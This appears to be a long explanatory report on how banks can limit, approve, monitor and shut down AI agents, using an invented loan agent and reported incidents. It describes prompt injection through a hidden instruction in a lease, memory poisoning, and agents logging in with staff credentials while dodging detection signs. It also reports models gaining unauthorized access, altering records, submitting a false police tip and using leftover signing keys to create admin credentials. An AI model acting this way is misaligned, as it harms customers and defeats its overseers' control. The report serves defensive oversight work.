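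A bank therefore can't use METR's figures to set a time limit, and has to time its own agents on its own tasks. An agent that worked ten times as fast as a person would need only two hours for a task that takes a person 20 hours, so a three-hour limit would not stop it.

A time limit also restricts an agent less as the agent gets faster. If a new model makes the loan agent twice as fast, it can do twice as much useful work in an hour, but also twice as much harm. Banks that rely on time limits should therefore check them whenever they change the model. A work cap still allows the same number of actions, but longer tasks will reach it more often.

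Banks may lose less from short limits than METR's figures suggest. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and according to the January post, time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with task lengths from actual work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A bank would thus probably lose most from a short limit on agents that write and repair code, and less from one on a loan agent that has to judge a bakery's prospects.

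METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, but a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. Few banks would let an agent work unchecked on loans for that long, whatever the time limit.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. For a bank, the trend is mainly a reason to review the limits on its agents every few months.

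### Restarting with saved notes

Agents often save notes so they can resume a long task. DBS already keeps the memory for its AI systems outside the model and passes on only what is new, which saves tokens. An agent with this kind of memory can stop at its time limit, restart and continue almost where it left off.

If the time and action counters reset at each restart, the limits no longer cap the total damage. The fast loan agent could restart all night and take 10 × 480 = 4,800 harmful actions instead of 200. The bank can prevent this by counting time and actions per day, across all runs, and by letting only a person or a separate program restart the agent.

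The notes can also carry a problem into the next run. Suppose a hidden instruction in a lease leads the loan agent to copy its emails to an outside address, and the agent saves this as a rule. A fresh start would have removed the instruction, but the notes bring it back. JPMorgan's letter lists "persistent memory poisoning" among the risks that firms should monitor for.

A safer design splits the work on a loan into stages: collecting documents, checking the figures and drafting the recommendation. Each stage has its own limits, and the work done in every stage also counts toward a total limit for the file. The next stage starts from the documents and checked figures in the loan system, without the agent's notes. This adds some work at each handover, and the agent may have to reread the lease. Neither Reuters nor the retellings mention whether banks let their agents keep notes or reset their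 limits after a restart.

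## Requiring human sign-off on agents' actions

Time limits and work caps contain the damage from actions nobody has checked. With human sign-off, the agent only proposes an action, and a named person decides whether it goes ahead.

Reuters reported little about human sign-off. Banks reportedly check whether a human approved an agent's actions, but this detail is retold without the number of sources behind it, and The News International doesn't mention approval. Such a check makes sense only if some actions need approval, and it is unclear which actions do, who approves them, and whether banks tightened the rules after July. BNY provides better evidence, having spoken publicly about how its staff review the work of several agents.

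### Forms of human oversight

People in the industry often say "human in the loop", which can mean several arrangements. This table applies four of them to the invented loan agent.

| Arrangement | What the loan officer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | Approves each document the agent opens, each email and each entry | Uses up most of the time the agent saves |
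| Approval above a threshold of money or risk | Approves emails to customers and the final recommendation | Misses harm below the threshold |
| Review after the fact | Reads a sample of yesterday's files | Comes too late to recall an email |
| Power to intervene | Watches the agent and can stop it, but need not approve anything | Works only if the officer notices a problem in time |

Only the first two are sign-off, because in the others the action takes effect without anyone's approval. If an officer can only intervene, the agent can keep acting until someone detects a problem, so the detection time in the formula above still matters. The officer also needs clear authority to step in. According to The Daily Record, bank supervisors were asking lenders about that authority in June.

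### One approval, step by step

Suppose the loan agent has finished the bakery's file and recommends lending the $80,000. A bank could handle the approval like this:

1. The agent submits its recommendation, and the loan system stores a fixed copy. If the agent changes anything afterwards, the change counts as a new proposal.
2. The officer sees the proposed loan, the revenue figure beside the tax return it came from, and any documents that are missing or disagree. The agent's summary isn't enough, because a model that misread the tax return will probably repeat the mistake in the summary.
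3. The system checks that the officer may approve loans of this size. The officer confirms with a physical security key as well as a password, so an agent that has found the password can't approve its own work.
4. The system records the exact version, the officer's name, the time, the decision and which documents the officer opened.
5. If the officer approves, an ordinary program carries out the stored version and nothing else.
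6. If the officer refuses, they give a reason. The agent may correct the file and submit it once more, after which a person takes over. Without that limit, the agent could keep rewording the recommendation until somebody accepted it.
7. If the officer doesn't respond within a working day, the proposal lapses and the system passes the file to a second officer. Treating silence as consent would let through the most unchecked work on the busiest days.

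### BNY's agents

BNY had two types of agent in mid-2025. One repaired code, doing the search and the coding alone before a manager approved the finished patch. The other validated payment instructions, and accounts from that summer don't mention a manager's approval for it.

HR Grapevine's *BNY Mellon gives agentic AI 'staff' logins & human managers* (2025) adds that BNY ran several copies of each type of agent and kept each copy within one team. The bank planned to let agents message their managers through workplace messaging when a problem needed a person's attention.

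BNY calls these agents "digital employees". Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that the bank had more than 100 by October 2025, and that a single digital employee can combine several agents. In February 2026, InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported 134, alongside about 48,100 human staff.

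Microsoft's case study *The making of a frontier firm*, which PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) dates to May, gives the most detailed account of the agents' work. It reports nearly 140 agents, each with a human supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews output. The table combines the case study's two payment examples with the older code-repair agent.

| BNY agent | What the agent does | What a person does | Date of account |
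|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | Finds a flaw and writes a patch | Approves the patch | Mid-2025 |
| Payment correction | Works out which country an address is in, checks the country code and corrects the payment | Reviews the corrected payment | May 2026 |
| Client inquiries | Reads a client's email, gathers records and drafts a reply | Reviews the reply before it goes out | May 2026 |

The payment agent is probably the validator from the 2025 reports, since BNY's staff built it in the spring of the previous year. They deliberately gave it one narrow task. For example, an address might contain only the word "York", which could be in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. The agent looks up the rest of the address with a mapping service and proposes the right country code.

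BNY still has agents that repair code, according to *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, a blog post by Forrester, a research company that worked with the bank. The post doesn't mention whether managers still approve the patches, so the evidence for that rule is more than a year old.

Microsoft reports that payment validations that used to take five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. It is unclear whether the 30 seconds include the human review. If they do, the reviewer has very little time, though perhaps enough to compare one address with one country code. Neither figure measures how many wrong corrections reviewers catch. Microsoft sells software to BNY, so it has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

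An agent's supervisor can't personally check everything the agent does. Rachel Lewis, BNY's head of payment operations, oversees nine digital employees and thousands of people, according to BrazilCham's *Digital employees, AI bootcamps* (2026), a repost of a feature from March. BNY's payments team used to make thousands of manual corrections a day. Most reviews therefore probably fall to staff below her, and how well sign-off works depends on their workload.

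BNY also approves each agent before it starts work. The process has 16 steps, including compliance checks and a model risk evaluation. In a case study, OpenAI (2025), another BNY supplier, describes a release board that reviews AI projects before the bank uses them. Once an agent is approved, nobody on the board sees its individual payments or emails. OpenAI (2025) also mentions approval flows built into Eliza, BNY's in-house AI platform, that don't burden users with manual steps. Some of those flows may be automatic and so involve no human sign-off.

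By November 2026 BNY was building Anthropic's Claude models into its operational workflows, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026). The latest account of BNY's approval steps dates from May, and the bank may have changed them since.

### Approval at other US banks

In July 2025 JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, called the amount of access an agent should have "an open question" that the bank might settle case by case, HR Grapevine reported. In a later article on securing AI agents, the bank recommends light safeguards for confined, read-only agents, but continuous enforcement and oversight for any agent that processes untrusted material, has access to sensitive data and can act on the outside world.

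The loan agent has all three, since it reads documents from applicants, holds their tax returns and sends emails. If an officer has to approve each email, the agent can no longer act on the outside world alone, so a hidden instruction in a lease can't make it send a tax return to a stranger without a person seeing the message first. But JPMorgan's principle does not require approvals, since a bank could provide continuous oversight with automatic monitoring instead.

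As described above, Bank of America demands that a human authorise every transfer by customers' outside agents. This does not show what the bank requires of its own agents.

Evident Insights' *How to unchain your agent* argues that banks lack a clear framework for how risk changes when software can make decisions and act on them. It says banks will probably keep humans in the loop until they have one.

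### The cost of approving every action

Deloitte warns that placing a person at every step of an agent's decisions could "negate efficiency gains" in many workflows. It gives no measurements to support this, but the loan agent shows how quickly approval time adds up.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bank receives 50 loan applications a day. Without the agent, an officer spends 45 minutes preparing each file and 10 minutes deciding. The agent takes 40 actions per file, including two emails and one recommendation. Approving the recommendation takes the officer 10 minutes, and approving any other action takes one minute.

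| Approval rule | Approvals a day | Officer's time per file | Officers' time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | None | 45 + 10 = 55 minutes | 45.8 hours |
| Every action | 2,000 | 39 + 10 = 49 minutes | 40.8 hours |
| Emails and recommendation | 150 | 2 + 10 = 12 minutes | 10 hours |
| Recommendation only | 50 | 10 minutes | 8.3 hours |

If officers approve every action, the agent saves only six minutes a file, not counting the cost of the model. If they approve only emails and recommendations, it saves 43 minutes. Letting the agent email customers unchecked would save only two more minutes.

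Larger volumes make it even harder for people to approve every action. The British bank Barclays uses Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, PYMNTS reports. If staff spent a minute checking each result, this would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts.

Approval time also limits how much time a faster agent can save. Amalgamated Bank and the financial technology company FIS project that their Claude-based agent will cut the time for investigating a suspected money-laundering case by about 98%, which would reduce an hour's work to 72 seconds. If an investigator then spent five minutes checking the result, the check would take about four times as long as the agent's work, and the total saving would fall to roughly 90%. It is unclear whether the projection includes human review.

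### Whether reviewers read what they approve

A person who approves many correct proposals may stop checking them. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to defer to a computer's answer. Reminding officers to read carefully may not prevent it, so a bank may also have to change what it asks them to read.

Suppose three of the loan agent's 150 daily emails and recommendations contain a serious error. If officers review only those 150 items and catch 90% of the errors, they stop an average of 2.7 a day. If they have to review all 2,000 daily actions and their catch rate drops to 50%, they stop an average of 1.5 of those three errors, plus half of any in the other 1,850 actions. Reviewing everything would therefore stop more errors only if those other actions contained more than 2.4 serious errors a day, because 0.5 × (3 + 2.4) = 2.7.

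Reviewers may do better with fewer items, depending on how much their catch rate falls as the number of items rises. The published accounts of BNY's agents give no catch rate, so they don't show whether this is true of BNY's reviewers.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether an officer is reading the items, either. In the example, an officer who approves all 150 without reading them is right 98% of the time, because 147 of them are fine. A careful officer would approve nearly as many. BNY's managers have a live dashboard that includes approval outcomes, which could show when refusals rise or fall but not whether the reviewers were right.

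A bank can test its loan officers by adding false recommendations to their queue, and counting how many they reject. It might add ten a month, with a safeguard that keeps any of them from becoming a loan. It could also have officers enter an applicant's revenue from the tax return before they see the agent's figure. This takes longer, but it forces them to open the return.

Reviewers can also reject too much. At BNY, some reviewers sent back payment agent responses that weren't wrong because they were used to the old way of working. The team responded with what Microsoft describes as coaching, recalibration and retraining. Unnecessary rejections waste time, but a bank that pushes reviewers to reject less may teach them to approve without reading.

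### Approving costly and irreversible actions

The usual solution to these problems is to require approval only for actions that could do serious harm or that the bank can't undo. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, advises banks to consider the consequences of an error as well as what an agent can do. The loan agent can order a credit report without approval because a mistaken order costs little and the broker limits how many it can order. It needs approval to send an email because nobody can reliably recall one. Saving a draft is easy to reverse if the loan system keeps earlier versions, but approving the loan commits the bank's money.

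American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* describes a presentation by two specialists, Gupta and Mittal. They found that AI made security analysts faster when it summarised, drafted and linked evidence, but created new incidents when teams had it make decisions or act on alerts. At BNY, payment and inquiry agents similarly prepare work that a person then releases.

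If an agent may send payments under $10,000 without approval, it could pay out $90,000 in ten payments of $9,000. The bank should therefore apply the threshold to running totals of payments to the same recipient and over the same day. It should also require approval for some sequences of actions, such as changing a customer's address and then ordering a new card, even if it would allow either action by itself.

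Banks can relax approval as they gather evidence, but gathering enough can take weeks. If officers check 300 of the loan agent's emails and find no errors, the statistical "rule of three" puts the true error rate below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, with about 95% confidence. At 100 emails a day, that check would take three days, but a 1% error rate could still mean one bad email every day. To lower the upper limit to one in 1,000, the officers would have to check 3,000 emails without finding an error, which would take 30 working days. The calculation assumes that the officers notice every error and that the agent's work stays the same, so the count has to start again when the bank changes the model.

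## Monitoring agents and protecting their activity records

A bank that checks a few thousand emails learns how an agent behaved during the weeks those emails cover. The agent may behave differently later even if the model stays the same, for instance when applicants start sending a new kind of tax form. Banks therefore also need to watch agents in daily use.

Four of Reuters' sources said banks were improving their ability to spot and stop harmful activity. One source said banks were keeping records where agents couldn't reach them, which partly reinforces older controls. The reports don't describe any bank's monitoring system, so the examples below apply ordinary security practice to the invented loan agent.

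### Why testing misses some behavior

Naresh Raheja, the former OCC official, says banks could test traditional models more thoroughly before use than they can test agents. A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number. A bank can run it on thousands of old loans and compare the scores with whether the borrowers repaid. The loan agent takes about 40 actions per file, and each result affects its next choice. With only three options at each step, there would be 3⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 12 billion billion.

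Most of those sequences are harmless variations, so testers don't need to try them all, but testers can easily miss a rare harmful one. If the agent completes 1,000 test files without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. At 50 files a day, that rate would mean a serious error about every seven working days.

Testers can also be wrong about how a test is set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Banks can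 therefore learn more from these incidents about how test setups fail than about how a loan agent would behave.

In its November framework for examiners, the OCC (2026) notes that its existing principles for managing model risk apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, which is consistent with Raheja's argument. Testing remains useful because it can reveal a fault before it harms a customer, while monitoring often reveals a fault only once the agent is acting on it.

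### From an action to an alert

Suppose an applicant's lease contains a hidden instruction to email the bank's customer list to an outside address. The monitoring could work like this:

1. The gateway and the mail server record each thing the agent tries to do. An entry gives the time, the agent's identity and credential, the model version, the request and the result. The document store records that the agent has just opened the lease.
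2. These systems send their entries to a separate log server within seconds. The agent has no login there.
3. A monitoring program compares the entries with fixed rules and with the agent's past behavior. A rule flags the request for the customer list, which the agent never needs. The comparison flags an email to an address that appears on no application.
4. The program combines both flags into one alert and sends it to the bank's security team, along with a link to the lease.
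5. An analyst pauses the agent and holds its unsent emails. The head of small-business lending, who is responsible for the agent, then looks for the same instruction in other files.

Fixed rules catch only what somebody thought of in advance. Comparing an agent's activity with its past behavior can catch problems nobody anticipated, but it also flags legitimate changes, such as a rush of applications at the end of the tax year. If the agent has misbehaved since its first day, the monitoring program will treat the misbehavior as normal.

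An agent's activity record should include the model version because the agent's behavior may change after an update. A bank that buys its model may depend on the supplier to announce updates, an example of the dependence on suppliers that JPMorgan Chase described to the Financial Stability Board.

An alert helps only if someone can act on it. If an analyst who receives one at 3 a.m. has to wait for the head of lending to arrive at nine, the agent could do harm for another six hours. The bank can avoid this delay by letting the analyst pause the agent before consulting its owner. Banks may not be ready to do this. In June, American Banker reported on a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, that found most banks unprepared to stop or report an AI model that had gone wrong. The study concerned AI models in general and came out before the July incident.

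### Records the agent can't change

If the loan agent writes its own activity record, whatever goes wrong with the agent can also damage the evidence. An agent assigned to clear failed tasks might delete the entries that describe the failures, without any intent to deceive. An attacker who has taken over the agent would have a reason to delete them.

The evidence on whether agents themselves tamper with records is mixed. Anthropic has published case studies in which models acted against their users' instructions, including by altering records and mislabeling a transcript. In the four cybersecurity incidents, however, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. Protecting the records is still worthwhile because a bank needs records it can trust to investigate any other problem.

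The loan agent shouldn't be able to read the log server either, because the entries may contain other customers' data and could show which actions set off an alert. The systems around the agent need permission only to add entries, not to change or delete them.

An administrator or an intruder may still be able to edit the log server. The bank can make the record tamper-evident, meaning that any change leaves a visible trace. A common method links the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before:

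**Fₙ = H(Eₙ, Fₙ₋₁)**

Here *Eₙ* is the new entry, *Fₙ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. The fingerprints in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Recorded action | Calculated from | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agent opens lease | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:03, agent requests customer list | Entry 2 and 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 10:04, agent writes to outside address | Entry 3 and b940 | 2fd8 |

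If someone changes entry 2 to "agent requests bakery's file", its fingerprint is no longer b940. Correcting that fingerprint changes the one for entry 3, and so on to the end of the record.

Someone with full control of the log server could change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. To guard against this, the bank can copy the latest fingerprint every few minutes to a system that a different team runs. A rewritten record would no longer match the copy. Entries added since the last copy could still be changed without detection, so the interval should be short.

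The bank can use the fingerprints to detect a change, but it needs a backup to restore the original text. Fingerprints also can't reveal an action that no system recorded, so JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) calls for records that are complete as well as tamper-evident. The bank can check for gaps by comparing its records with someone else's. If the credit bureau bills the bank for 52 reports and the broker recorded 50 orders, two orders are missing from the broker's records.

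### Agents using employees' credentials

A complete activity record can still name the wrong person, for example when the loan agent logs in with an officer's password. The News International reports that banks are studying how to detect this, but nobody has reported that a bank has solved it.

The reports don't name the signs that banks are examining. The table gives four plausible ones and the ways each could mislead.

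| Sign | What might point to an agent | Why it could be the officer | How an agent could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The account opens 30 files in a minute | The officer is running an approved export | A slow model or a slow system holds the agent to a human pace |
| Hours | The account is active at 3 a.m. | The officer is traveling or working late | The agent runs during office hours |
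| Sequence of systems | The account goes straight to a credit bureau the officer has never used | The officer is covering for a colleague | The agent follows the same written procedure as the officer |
| Device | The login comes from a server instead of the officer's laptop | The officer is using a remote desktop, which runs on a server | The agent runs on the officer's laptop |

Combining the signs helps less than it may seem, because they often occur together for innocent reasons. An officer covering for a colleague while traveling might work at odd hours, on an unfamiliar device, in systems the officer rarely opens. The program would count three warnings, all with the same harmless cause.

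Linking the officer's log entries to the agent's can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the agent opens a spreadsheet containing an officer's password, and 20 seconds later the officer's account logs in from the agent's network segment, where an officer would have no reason to log in. This works only if both sets of entries reach the same log server with accurate timestamps.

A bank can also plant a decoy, such as a login for an invented employee, in a shared folder. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any attempt is worth investigating, whether it comes from an agent, an intruder or a curious employee. The decoy would not expose an agent that picked a real password from the same folder.

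Requiring a physical security key for each login would prevent many of these cases, but an agent on the officer's own computer may be able to use a session the officer has already opened.

### False alarms

Even an accurate monitoring program produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are very rare. In an invented example, a bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The program catches 90% of the harmful actions, or nine, and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Analysts receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than one in 100 points to a harmful action.

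The general formula is:

**Share of alerts that are real = c × h ÷ (c × h + f × (n − h))**

Here *n* is the number of actions, *h* the number of harmful ones, *c* the share of harmful actions the program catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. The next table keeps the catch rate at 90% and uses an assumed five minutes of analyst time per alert.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real | Analysts' time a day |
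|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

At the highest rate, the bank would need more than ten analysts working full days, and they would soon learn to expect alerts to be false. But reducing false alarms usually means catching fewer harmful actions. If the 0.01% setting caught only half of them, analysts would receive 15 alerts a day, but five harmful actions would go undetected.

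Average performance reveals little in the example because 99.99% of the actions are harmless. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the OCC framework, notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

Anthropic's search for more incidents like the four it already knew about shows how rare such cases can be. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models did, in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents and no others as severe, which is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Because the first stage looked for internet access rather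 than harm, the other flags were not necessarily false alarms.

At one minute each, 9.2 million transcripts would take a person about 77 working years to read, so Anthropic had little choice but to use an AI model for the second stage. A bank could likewise use simple rules to select suspicious runs and have a model read them before an analyst does. The model can make mistakes, too. Claude found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but this doesn't show how many others it might have missed.

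A program also can't find anything in records it never receives. Anthropic's earlier scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. It left out another set in which Claude also had access, including a January 2026 transcript of the fourth incident. Anthropic found that set only in August. A bank would have the same gap if a team ran an unregistered agent whose actions never reached the log server.

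### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed further problems. In some cases Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. In another it had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than that in the four earlier incidents.

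Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude used the Philadelphia police's tip form to say it had seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

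The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". It is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and how much passed between then and its report to the police.

Anthropic could later quote Claude's message, so it had kept a record, but nobody picked out the message or reported it promptly. Claude's instructions ruled out logins, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. A monitor that checked only for those prohibited actions would probably have missed the tip.

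A delay this long would make the limits on an agent's work ineffective. The loan agent handles 50 files a day and takes about 40 actions on each, or about 2,000 actions a day. If nobody noticed a problem for 60 days, the agent could take about 120,000 harmful actions. But the false tip was a single action by an AI company's test model, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic's monitoring catches similar behavior in time.

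Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". A bank could similarly keep its agents off live systems until its monitoring has caught a series of staged incidents.

### Flagging risky actions in advance

Some monitoring can stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each false alarm interrupts legitimate work, so a bank might reserve automatic blocking for actions the loan agent never has a good reason to take, such as contacting the payment system.

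*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research system at the British bank that "reads the mind" of agents and flags those about to do something risky. This description suggests that the system examines the model's internal activity or written reasoning, as well as its actions. To try this, a US bank might need a model it can run itself, because a supplier may return only the model's finished answer.

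## Shutting agents down and keeping the bank running

When an analyst concludes that an alert is real, the bank needs a quick way to stop the agent and another way to get its work done. The News International reports that banks are reviewing kill switches and testing backup processes for three functions. One of Reuters' sources described the backup tests. The reports don't mention any bank having to use a kill switch on an agent.

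### The steps of a shutdown

Closing the loan agent's program would not be enough, because its work is spread across several systems. A full shutdown has six steps:

1. Stop new instructions. The bank closes the queue that feeds applications to the agent and turns off any schedule that would start it again. Runs already under way may need a separate command. In software from ServiceNow, which companies use to run agents, switching an agent off prevents new runs, but an administrator has to cancel the current ones separately.
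2. Withdraw credentials. The access service disables the agent's identity, and the broker stops ordering credit reports for it.
3. Disconnect the agent from other systems. The gateway blocks all traffic from the agent's network segment. This also stops tokens that haven't expired and passwords the bank doesn't know the agent has.
4. Find and end the processes the agent started. A process is a running program, such as a second agent or a task that checks a mailbox every hour. Staff copy its working memory first, because the memory disappears when the process ends.
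5. Preserve the records. The activity record is already on the log server, but the agent's notes and temporary files are on its own servers. Staff copy them before anyone wipes those machines.
6. Settle half-finished work. For each open file, an officer decides whether to complete, reverse or redo what the agent began.

The bank can automate the first three steps and run them within seconds. If it withdrew credentials but left the queue open, the agent would keep taking new files it couldn't finish. If staff ended processes before disconnecting the agent, a process they had missed could restart the others.

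The danger in the last step is repeating something the agent has already done. An officer who can't tell whether the agent ordered a credit report may order another, which costs only a few dollars, but a repeated payment could cost $80,000. Giving every action a unique reference number lets the receiving system detect and reject a repeat.

Reuters' reporting on kill switches covers disconnecting malfunctioning or compromised agents, which is the third step, and identifying any processes they created, which is part of the fourth. Banks are also keeping records out of agents' reach, which helps with the fifth step. It is unclear whether the kill switches under review would withdraw credentials or deal with half-finished work.

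### Processes left behind

Suppose the loan agent is waiting for the bakery's missing lease and has started a small program that checks for the owner's reply. If the bank stops only the agent, the program keeps running and may start a new agent to read the lease when it arrives.

Helper agents cause the same problem. The software company SoftwareSeni writes in *The 35% Problem* that when a company stops an agent that directs others, the helpers keep their original credentials and carry on working. SoftwareSeni therefore divides a kill switch into three layers: withdrawing credentials, ending current sessions and deactivating the agent. Using only one layer leaves other parts running.

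Staff can find these processes by checking the "started by" entry in each one's record. This can fail if the agent used another system to run a task, because the entry may name that system instead. Staff then have to search the task lists of every system the agent could write to. A safer design has each process request approval from a control service every minute and shut down if it receives none.

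An agent can also leave behind information that another agent uses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an August article on OpenAI's technical report, describes a case from 19 July in which one of OpenAI's internal models found signing-key material left by earlier agent activity. Such a key lets its holder issue credentials that other systems will trust, and the model used this one to create a new administrator credential. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to replace the key as well as disable the first agent's credentials.

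OpenAI's agents had also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. A bank's kill switch should therefore run on equipment that its agents can't administer, with credentials stored elsewhere.

Unused software can cause harm years later if nobody removes it. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated a dormant test program while installing new software. The program made millions of mistaken trades and lost $440 million within 45 minutes, American Banker reports. Knight's program was not an AI agent, but the case shows why a bank should delete a stopped agent's leftover tasks instead of just switching them off.

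### Why stopping an agent can do harm

Knight's loss also led to a debate about kill switches. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates securities markets, advocated kill switches for trading platforms. Industry experts warned that shutting down trading algorithms could backfire, according to *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*. For example, a firm that loses its connection halfway through a series of trades may be unable to sell what it has just bought.

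A bank faces a similar problem when it shuts down an agent that screens payments for fraud. It can let payments through unchecked, which helps thieves, or hold them, which may leave customers unable to pay wages or rent. The Philadelphia Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, argues that delay has replaced model accuracy as the main weakness in fighting AI-driven fraud, because fraud now moves faster than companies usually make decisions. It recommends creating a bottleneck to allow more time to respond. That advice supports holding the riskiest payments while the agent is off.

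A bank may also lose an agent without choosing to stop it, for example if the supplier withdraws the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that was with a House committee in early September (Goryachev, 2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a powerful AI system after certain incidents. If such an order covered a model that a bank's agents use, those agents would stop too. Backup processes are therefore useful even to a bank that never expects to use its own kill switch.

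### The backup processes in testing

The backup tests cover loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, according to The News International. American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI* reports that the first two are among bankers' leading uses for agents, with 61% citing loan processing and 64% fraud detection in a survey by the consultancy Capgemini.

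The reports don't describe the backups. The table shows plausible ones.

| Function | What happens if the agent simply stops | Possible backup | What limits the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan processing | Applications pile up and applicants hear nothing | Officers prepare files, with help from an older program | Officers' time |
| Fraud detection | The bank releases or holds payments without a review | An older scoring program flags payments, and analysts review the riskiest | Minutes available before a payment has to go out |
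| Financial-crime reviews | Alerts about possible money laundering wait | Investigators take the most serious alerts first | The number of trained investigators |

In *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026), Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly says that banks use AI mainly for legwork on loan files, such as updating a borrower's credit score. Staff know how to do this routine work, but a bank that has relied on an agent for a year may no longer have enough people to do it.

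The bank can reduce the shortage by going back to conventional software. Unleash, which sells tools for switching software features on and off, gives the example of an agent that approves loans outside the bank's criteria. The bank switches back to its earlier rules-based system and keeps lending while it investigates. This works only if the bank has kept the old system running and its lending rules up to date.

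With fraud, the bank also has to decide which payments to leave unreviewed. Suppose an ordinary program flags 1,000 payments a day and an agent reviews them. If the bank shuts the agent down, analysts who take five minutes per payment would need 83 hours to review them all. If they have only 20 hours, they can review 240 payments, and the bank needs a rule for the other 760. It might hold those to new recipients and release the rest.

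Financial-crime reviews can usually wait longer than payments, but shutting down their agents may cause a worse staff shortage. In the earlier example based on Amalgamated Bank's projection, an agent and a human check took just over six minutes in total on a case that would take an investigator an hour. Without the agent, the same investigators could handle about a tenth as many cases.

To find such shortages, the bank has to switch the agent off for a planned period and count how much work staff complete, because a written plan won't reveal them. Sumeet Chabria, chief executive of the consultancy Thoughtlinks and a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch "you haven't tested in production isn't a control".

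### The loan agent stopped at noon

Suppose an analyst stops the loan agent at noon on Tuesday because it tried to email a customer list to an outside address. The bank receives 50 applications a day, spread evenly from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. All the numbers are invented.

| Applications | Number | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Already decided that morning | 20 | Check the agent's figures again before releasing money |
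| Waiting for an officer's approval | 2 | Discard the recommendation and prepare the file again |
| In preparation | 3 | Start again and find out what the agent asked the applicant for |
| Due that afternoon | 25 | Prepare the file without the agent |

Discarding the agent's work on five files adds less than four hours of preparation and protects the bank from errors that a hidden instruction may have caused. A reviewer from a different team can recheck the 20 decided files in another 3.3 hours, at 10 minutes each.

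With the agent running, officers spend 12 minutes on each file, or 10 hours a day in total, which two officers can easily handle. Without it, each file takes 55 minutes. By noon on Wednesday, 25 more applications have arrived, bringing the number of files to complete since the shutdown to 55.

| Officers working only on these files | Files finished in one working day | Backlog at noon on Wednesday |
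|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 38 |
| 4 | 34 | 21 |
| 6 | 52 | 3 |

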